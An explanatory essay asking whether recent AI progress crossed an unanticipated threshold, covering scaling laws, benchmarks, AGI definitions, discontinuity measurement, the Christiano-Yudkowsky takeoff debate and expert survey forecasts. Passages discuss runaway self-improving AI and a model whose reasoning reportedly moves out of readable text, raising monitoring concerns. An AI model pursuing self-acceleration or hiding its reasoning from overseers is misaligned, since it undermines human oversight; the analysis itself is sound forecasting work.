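# Did recent AI progress cross a threshold that forecasters failed to anticipate?

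## What is being claimed about recent AI progress?

A large language model is a neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units) that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Their abilities have grown quickly since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, when leading systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from simple instructions. Leading systems now do both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

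Some people conclude from this record that AI has crossed a threshold that forecasters failed to anticipate. Others see fast but gradual improvement in systems that still fall short of general intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on how developers train these models and how researchers test them.

### How a language model learns

Training starts from a network whose connection strengths, called weights or parameters, are random numbers. Developers feed the network text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. The network picks up a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge without anyone writing it in, because both help with the prediction. This stage, called pretraining,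 can take months for a large commercial model, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so developers train it further. In finetuning, they train it on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference tuning, people (or, increasingly, another model) judge which of several answers is best, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the kind they prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether the answer is right or the code runs, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Because no person has to judge each answer, developers can do this on a very large scale, but only for tasks where a machine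 can check the result, which excludes tasks such as writing a screenplay.

Developers can also wrap the finished model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. The model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. A model used this way is called an agent.

### Loss, training compute and scaling laws

Developers track pretraining with the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. It cannot reach zero in practice because ordinary text is partly unpredictable.

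Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to adjust the weights.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects these quantities with the loss. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes in 2020 and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the result in 2022 with fits to more than 400 models and arrived at this formula:

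loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself. The middle term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last term shrinks as it trains on more text. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, equivalent to the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute but lowers the loss only to about 1.89. Returns diminish predictably, so a developer can estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

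The formula predicts loss, but people argue about abilities, such as whether a model can pass a bar exam or repair a program, and no term in the equation represents these. A researcher in 2022 could have known quite precisely what loss a much larger model would reach and still have had little idea what it would be able to do. Scaling laws of this type also describe pretraining, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use. A smooth pretraining curve is therefore weaker evidence about the newest models than it was about those of 2022.

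### Benchmarks and saturation

Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. GPQA Diamond consists of expert-level multiple-choice science questions. In SWE-bench, the model has to write repairs for faults in real software. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right, on a single attempt or within a set number of attempts. A model can score well from memory if the questions leak into its training text, so benchmark makers often keep part of the set private.

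A benchmark saturates when the best scores approach the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked. Researchers then build a harder benchmark, on which scores start low and climb again. Progress will look like a series of leaps to someone who follows only the headlines, partly because each benchmark measures only a limited range of ability.

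High scores can also mislead about usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how much a system helps in practice, because real work includes unfamiliar interfaces and odd problems that tests leave out. It also calls current abilities "jagged", since the same system may do very well on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task.

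### What people mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues define it as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. Wording has a large effect on forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

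*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that more than seventy definitions of intelligence were already in circulation two decades ago. According to the paper, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed over whether it counted as general intelligence. Many current definitions come from the companies that build the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each company's definition tends to reflect the features of its own product.

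Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is, which explains some of the disagreement about when AGI arrives. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the distinction with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. People who care mainly about generality can date AGI to several years ago, while those who want expert performance in every field will date it later and may not think it has arrived.

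### Surprise and change in kind

The popular statement that AI has crossed a threshold nobody saw coming contains two claims. The surprise claim is that forecasters did not expect this progress, or expected it much later. Some prominent researchers say this was true of them. The change-in-kind claim is that the progress is more than further improvement of the same sort.

Some people claim that AI has changed in kind. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models, and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Elon Musk and Sam Altman go further in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, suggesting that AI may have passed the point beyond which people cannot predict its development. Others deny that AI has changed in kind. The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the singularity claim "laughable", and the Cambridge computer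 scientist Jon Crowcroft attributes a recent AI break-in to bad network security. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power.

These people often don't contradict one another. Agüera y Arcas has in mind an open-ended range of tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A model can meet Agüera y Arcas's standard and fail Marcus's even if both men are right about what it does. Several of the people who say AI has crossed a threshold run companies that sell the models.

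AI progress can surprise forecasters without being a change in kind. Suppose that a model's loss falls exactly along the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and its abilities improve just as smoothly. A forecaster who never looked at the curve and expected good legal reasoning around 2045 will be astonished, even though progress stayed on trend. A change in kind can also happen without surprising forecasters much. Musser writes that Ben Goertzel and other AGI researchers of the 1990s fully expected machines to surpass people one day. If a machine did so tomorrow, they might be surprised by the date but hardly by the event.

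AI progress that exceeds experts' forecasts suggests a break in the trend only if the experts extrapolated that trend, and did so competently. It also matters what surprised people. ChatGPT caught Google off guard in 2022, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025), but a company can be unprepared for a rival's product without having misjudged the underlying technology.

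The sense of living at a turning point is weak evidence too. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, points out in the Live Science article that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every position on it. People in 2023 could have had the same feeling as people in 2026 without any break in the curve.

### The steps that people call jumps

Most versions of the change-in-kind claim point to one or more of these releases:

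- ChatGPT, November 2022: OpenAI put a language model behind a chat window, so that people with no technical training could ask for an essay, an explanation or a piece of code in ordinary words.
- GPT-4, March 2023: OpenAI's next large model did well on professional exams, including the bar exam, on which its predecessor had done badly.
- Reasoning models, from September 2024: beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to work through long chains of intermediate steps, so that more computing at the time of use brought better answers.
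- Coding agents, late 2025: models in a harness could read a body of code, change it, run the tests and carry on for long stretches with little supervision.
- Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026: Anthropic used this model in Project Glasswing, which, Live Science reports, found thousands of previously undetected security flaws in software.
- GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: this was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, as the company explains in Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026).
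- GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the company presents a model that does professional and scientific work better than GPT-6 Astra and at a much lower cost per task.

The entries are new in different ways. ChatGPT was largely a new way to use existing technology, and an interface can astonish the public without any new ability behind it. Reasoning models were trained with a different method. GPT-6 Astra may also have a different design. Rediff cites reports that it uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal computation.

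Some of the proposed dates are uncertain. Late 2025 is a common choice for coding agents, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) traces the start of the agentic era, for many developers, to Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, the first of which came out in mid-2024. If Anthropic is right, agents had been writing code and using tools for more than a year by late 2025, and may have become more dependable then.

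OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November. OpenAI's announcement focuses on cost and on the quality of slides, spreadsheets and code, which sounds like ordinary improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. That would be more significant, but the claim deserves caution because it rests on a single secondary report.

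Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has postponed pretraining the next Claude model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The company is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

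## What would a threshold claim have to show?

Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, also objects that none of the executives who claim AI has reached the singularity have defined what they mean by it. The same objection applies to most talk of thresholds in AI. People use the word "threshold" for at least five different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

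### Five kinds of threshold

A scale threshold is a model size, an amount of training compute or a loss at which an ability appears abruptly. To find one, researchers need a family of similar models at closely spaced sizes. The smaller models should do no better than chance, and performance should then climb steeply over a narrow range. The claim fails if models of intermediate size improve steadily, or if the jump disappears once researchers give partial credit. Abilities that appear this way are often called "emergent", but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a sudden rise in accuracy is not enough to justify the term. They also want evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally in a way that allows a new and simpler description of its workings.

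A trend break is a jump in capability, or a lasting change in its rate of growth, that the earlier trend does not predict. Showing a break requires a measure with enough history to establish a trend, and new results that fall well outside any reasonable continuation of it. Showing a change in the rate of growth requires several such results in a row, because one good year may be luck. The case for a break is weak if the results fit another sensible curve through the same history, or if growth soon returns to its old rate.

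The general-intelligence threshold is the point at which a system meets a stated criterion for general intelligence. The best evidence would be that the system passes on unfamiliar tasks, judged by a criterion written before the system existed. If the system fails any required part of the criterion, the claim is false. How fast the system improved is irrelevant, since a system could take twenty years to meet the criterion and still meet it. No test can settle whether the criterion was a good one.

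A practical threshold is the level of reliability at which a system becomes worth using for a job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the system must get all of them right, and errors at different steps are independent. A system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the job in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in 82%. An improvement of four percentage points per step can therefore make a system worth using without any break in the trend. The claim would be supported if people in real workplaces kept using the system and got more done, even after accounting for checking and corrections. Announcements by employers are poor evidence. Marcus describes a "Klarna Effect", in which companies boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. Rehiring on a large scale would count against the claim for those jobs.

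The feedback threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Showing that AI has crossed it would take more than evidence that AI helps its developers. Each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, even with the same number of researchers and the same supply of chips. If a company is also hiring and buying chips, its faster progress could come from those additions instead of from AI. The claim fails if the benefit of AI assistance shrinks with each round because the remaining problems are harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much weaker claim. The Week reports that he sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems but says they cannot yet learn continually.

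### Measuring a jump in years

For trend breaks there is a body of evidence from outside AI. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for abrupt progress in the history of technology, to learn how often it happens and whether people should expect it in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers ships, bridges, explosives, telegraph cables and much else. The group expressed the size of each jump as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once:

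size of jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous value

Suppose a hypothetical record rose from 40 units in 2000 to 60 in 2010, then reached 100 in 2014. At the earlier rate of 2 units a year, the last 40 units would have taken 20 years. They took 4, so the jump was 16 years.

The subtraction at the end matters for fields that have stood still. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if a record does not move for a century and then advances by exactly as much as people would have expected over that century, the jump is zero. The group called jumps of at least ten years moderate and jumps of at least a hundred years large. It also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. A new point that misses a line drawn through sparse, scattered data is not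 very surprising, because the line was already doubtful.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found large jumps in 15 of them. Twelve of those trends had large jumps that were robust, and ten events accounted for all of these robust jumps. On average, about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The group also warns that its data probably contain many minor errors.

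Large jumps do happen. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought about 2,000 years of progress in how fast a short message could cross the ocean. The two AI cases in the collection were smoother. Ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was not a jump of that size either, although the group had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

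AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument the group has seen justifies giving a large jump in AI a higher probability than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, but it calls the question open. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but direct measurements of AI can shift the estimate far from it.

### How the method can create or remove a jump

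The answer depends on which earlier years count as the trend and on the shape of the curve. Suppose that the invented record above had stood at 35 in 1960. Measured from 1960 to 2010, progress averaged only half a unit a year, so the same result in 2014 becomes a jump of 76 years. If the record grows by a constant percentage each year, the formula should use logarithms of the values, and the jumps shrink:

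| Assumed trend before 2014 | Starting in 1960 | Starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (same number of units each year) | 76 years | 16 years |
| Exponential (same percentage each year) | 43 years | 9 years |

Depending on the curve fitted to earlier progress, the same set of records can yield anything from a jump of 75 years to one too small for AI Impacts to report. AI Impacts chose between fits by judgment. It favoured exponential curves in doubtful cases, and when a trend seemed to have sped up, it generally started a new one at the third point.

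The size of a historical jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. If progress was linear or exponential, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876. With a hyperbolic curve, which grows by an increasing percentage over time, none of those jumps reaches ten years. The steamship *Great Eastern* falls from about 400 years ahead of its time to 11 or 13. Land speed records had no ten-year jumps against a single straight line, but they had four when AI Impacts split the history into several straight lines.

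The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of curve. Someone who has already decided that a technology was revolutionary, or routine, can usually find a measure that supports that view. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, because that record had risen very slowly since the pyramids. Compared with the tallest structures still standing at the time, it was a jump of 54 years. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per unit weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were an advance in energy per dollar.

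A threshold of ten or a hundred years also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires roughly a thousandfold improvement on top of the expected growth. A model that arrived 18 months ahead of such a trend would matter a great deal to its users, but AI Impacts would not count it. For AI, the size of a jump in months is more informative than whether it exceeds ten years.

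The formula also measures only single steps, but a lasting change in the rate of growth can matter more. The record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts both a step in capability and a step in its rate of change as discontinuities. It treats growth that keeps accelerating along one unchanging curve as continuous.

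### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

Several of these criteria come from an older argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from being a useful tool to transforming the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that this would probably be gradual. Somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anyone builds the good one, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have enormous effects. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

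Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that one with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not slightly slower versions of it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started working at the University of Chicago, the pile of material was almost identical but did not work.

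The reactor example depends on the multiplication factor. Each fission (the splitting of an atom) releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the factor is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, after 10,000 generations it has died out with a factor of 0.999 but grown to about 22 million fissions per generation with a factor of 1.001. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to behave similarly, so that a tiny difference in design could separate a system that stalls from one that runs away.

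Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* largely agrees. A program that helps engineers write code already contributes a little to AI research, and the human labour needed for each discovery could fall gradually towards zero. The post also doubts the comparison with a nuclear reactor, because an AI has no obvious equivalent of the neutrons that a reactor loses. Still, Yudkowsky had shown that smooth inputs can produce abrupt outputs, and there could be a feedback threshold even if designs have changed gradually.

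The two men also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build reactors and spacecraft, and Yudkowsky took this as proof that a small change in design can produce a wide range of abilities. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. A neglected ability can improve suddenly once selection favours it, whereas AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they would find easy gains early. Yudkowsky granted that this difference might change the curve of progress, but he thought the human case still showed that such designs exist. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy considerably, but it depends on companies noticing the easy gains, and they may overlook some.

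The argument was also about which measure to use. In comments that the blog post reproduces, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern replied that such scores, like the loss in a scaling law, do not show which useful abilities will appear. The blog post makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor journal paper, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, transforms society.

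Christiano thought this objection let his opponents off too easily. If prediction scores were the wrong measure, they could name a better one, such as revenue or the number of jobs that AI does, and he would predict gradual progress on that too. This is a fair demand. Anyone who claims an abrupt change in "what matters" should say beforehand how to measure it. Those who claim smooth progress should also keep to the chosen measure rather than switch to whichever curve happens to be smooth.

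Recent events have not settled the dispute. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected fairly steady growth for some time, but Yudkowsky expected it to end abruptly, so smooth trends so far do not refute him. They eventually found a nearer-term disagreement, over how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their views were also closer than their debate suggests, since Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

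Gradual progress can still be fast. Tom Davidson's model, the subject of *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is continuous, but he predicts that AI will take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Why surprise does not establish a break

The history of technology has examples of surprise and discontinuity both together and apart.

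The Chicago reactor crossed a real threshold that its builders had predicted. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and calculated in advance roughly when the pile would sustain a reaction. By contrast, according to Gwern, GPT-3 shocked nearly everyone who had dismissed simply making models larger, although its prediction scores were close to the existing trend.

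The arrival of high-temperature superconductors was both abrupt and surprising. The 1987 material was a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and it belonged to a family of ceramics where few physicists had thought to look. Chess programs improved without a sudden jump in their ratings. A computer's victory over the world champion in 1997 may well have astonished the public, but it did not surprise people who had followed the ratings and extrapolated the trend.

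So people's calm doesn't prove that progress was continuous either. Bostrom compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a falling traveller can cross without noticing anything.

Surprise might still be a useful clue if breaks usually surprised people and smooth growth usually did not. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the clue:

P(break | surprise) = P(surprise | break) × P(break) / P(surprise)

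The left side is the probability that a break occurred, given that people were surprised. The following numbers are made up for illustration. Imagine 1,000 periods of rapid progress, of which 100 contain a real break. Breaks surprise most experts 90% of the time, which makes 90 surprises. Suppose experts also tend to underestimate steady exponential growth, so that 60% of the 900 smooth periods surprise them. That adds 540 surprises. Only 90 of the 630 surprises then come from a break, so learning that experts were surprised raises the probability of a break from 10% to about 14%.

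The same surprise would be much stronger evidence of a break if it came from better forecasters. If smooth growth surprised them only 10% of the time, 90 surprises would come from breaks and 90 from smooth periods, so the probability of a break given a surprise would be 50%. The track record of the people who were surprised therefore matters as much as how strongly they reacted.

Measurement can show that a break is likely even when surprise alone does not. Suppose researchers check each of the 630 surprises in the first example against a measure they chose in advance. They find a clear departure from the trend in 70% of the real breaks and, through bad luck or bad data, in 5% of the smooth periods. These departures include 63 real breaks and 27 false alarms, so finding one raises the probability of a break from 14% to 70%.

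## Did researchers expect these abilities to be decades away?

The longest record of what AI researchers expected is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Its headline date is a forecast for machines that do everything better than people, which most researchers do not think exist yet. People who say that experts thought today's AI was decades away often have this date in mind. The survey's predictions about single tasks are easier to check.

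### Four surveys since 2016

For its first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading AI venues, and for the later ones it expanded this to six venues. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to say when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone would use them for it.

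| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues give 2060 as the figure for the 2022 survey because AI Impacts had slightly changed its code and cleaned the data better since it first published the result.

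AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers date from December 2024, before most coding agents and all 2026 models were released. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake.

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are due to time passing, and the other 19 to revisions of the expected date. That date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those months.

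Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. However, three is a small number, and one major piece of news could account for most of the change.

The new evidence changed when researchers expected HLMI more than what they expected to follow it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the same 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

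### How reliable is a date like 2047?

The headline year does not mean that researchers agree on it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through them to get that person's probability that HLMI will exist by any year t. It then averages the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, even though only one of them put the chance at 50%. The method can also shift the result. The 2016 answers on full automation of labour give 122 years when averaged this way, but the median respondent's answer was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

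The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first group expected HLMI in 17 years and the second in 34. That difference is larger than the revision between 2022 and 2023. The revision was still real, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, and even the second group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined group had in 2022.

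Low response rates may also have biased the surveys. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts later found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule out a difference in opinions between those who responded and those who didn't. The newest survey's forecast dates may instead be too late. Portfolio reports that it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress and now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

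### Every task, but not every job

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, which means that for every occupation somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Here too respondents should judge feasibility, not adoption. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The probability of full automation by a given year should then be at least as high as the probability of HLMI:

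P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The answers break this rule badly. In the newest survey, the date for full automation is 2098, which is 56 years after the date for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. But it chose the groups at random, and groups of that size should give similar answers to similar questions. Grace and colleagues don't know why they didn't. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue undisturbed. The question about occupations follows a series about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and respondents also have to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles. Some people may also have answered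 about adoption despite the instructions, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expected AI that does everything better than people to sit largely unused for generations. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard. Their answers about which jobs would be automated last are open to a similar suspicion. In 2023, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field, where AI has since advanced particularly fast.

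Two nearly equivalent questions produced dates 56 years apart, so neither date is strong evidence on its own. The same survey can be quoted to show that experts were complacent (2098) or alarmed (2042). The direction of change is more reliable, because both dates have moved earlier since 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large disagreements among them limit how many can be close to the truth.

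### Predictions about single tasks

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. A task can become feasible before anyone demonstrates it publicly, so the years in the last column are the latest plausible ones. Some of those years also depend on judgment, because nobody tested the systems against the exact wording.

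| Task | Year given a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 (2016 survey) | 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | About 2023 |
| Write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 (2016 survey); 2027 (2022 survey) | About 2022 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 (2016 survey) | About 2023 |
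| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (2016 survey) | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 (2016 survey) | Not by 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 (2016 survey) | Not by 2024 |
| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 (2016 survey) | No known example |

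The Putnam is an annual mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, so hard that many entrants score close to zero. In 2016 researchers thought AI would need another 34 years to match its winners. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The questions had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions. But the following month the start-up Axiom reported computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems on the new 2025 paper, though its system found some of them only after the exam time had ended. Even allowing for both caveats, the date predicted in 2016 was about 25 years too late.

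Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write essays, translate and write simple programs within about ten years, so "decades away" is an exaggeration for these abilities. All three arrived one to three years early, but someone who believed the survey would not have been astonished by ChatGPT.

The Python forecast is more embarrassing, since respondents in the summer of 2022 put this ability about five years away, a later date than the 2016 respondents had given. OpenAI's Codex, a language model for programming, had been available to some developers since August 2021, and GitHub was already selling a coding assistant based on it. Codex made plenty of mistakes, but it was best at short functions such as a sorting routine. Many respondents either set a very high standard or did not know what existing systems could do. If they did not know, part of the later surprise came from inattention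 rather than a leap in the technology.

Researchers also expected some abilities too soon, most clearly in robotics. They expected robots to fold laundry by 2022, but that didn't happen, and survey respondents in 2023 still expected it within ten years. A robot made by Physical Intelligence folded clothes in 2024, but far more slowly than a shop employee. Current methods suit text, code and competition mathematics because training data are plentiful or a program can check the answer. Robots have much less data to learn from and have to handle objects that bend and slip.

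After ChatGPT, respondents moved their HLMI date by 13 years but their task forecasts by much less. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that 21 had moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. If researchers had concluded that AI had advanced sharply in every area, the task forecasts should have moved further. The change in the HLMI date may have come more from a new view of what is possible in principle than from reassessing each step on the way.

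By 2023 respondents expected only six of the 39 tasks to be more than ten years off. Their forecasts were 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematics forecasts already look too late, given how early AI mastered the Putnam. The forecast for research papers is harder to judge. In 2025 a system from Sakana AI wrote a paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference.

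Researchers expected some current abilities, especially advanced mathematics, to be decades away. They expected most of the everyday language and programming skills that made ChatGPT famous to arrive within about a decade.

### Prominent researchers who changed their minds

Some of the best-known statements of surprise come from people who had spent their careers studying AI. These statements are mostly about the future of AI in general, so they resemble the HLMI question more than the task questions.

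Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He no longer believed that, and soon afterwards gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He said in interviews that spring that he had always assumed making artificial networks more like the brain would improve them. He had come to think that large language models might already have a better way of learning than brains do, partly because thousands of copies of the same network can learn from different data and share the results by exchanging weights.

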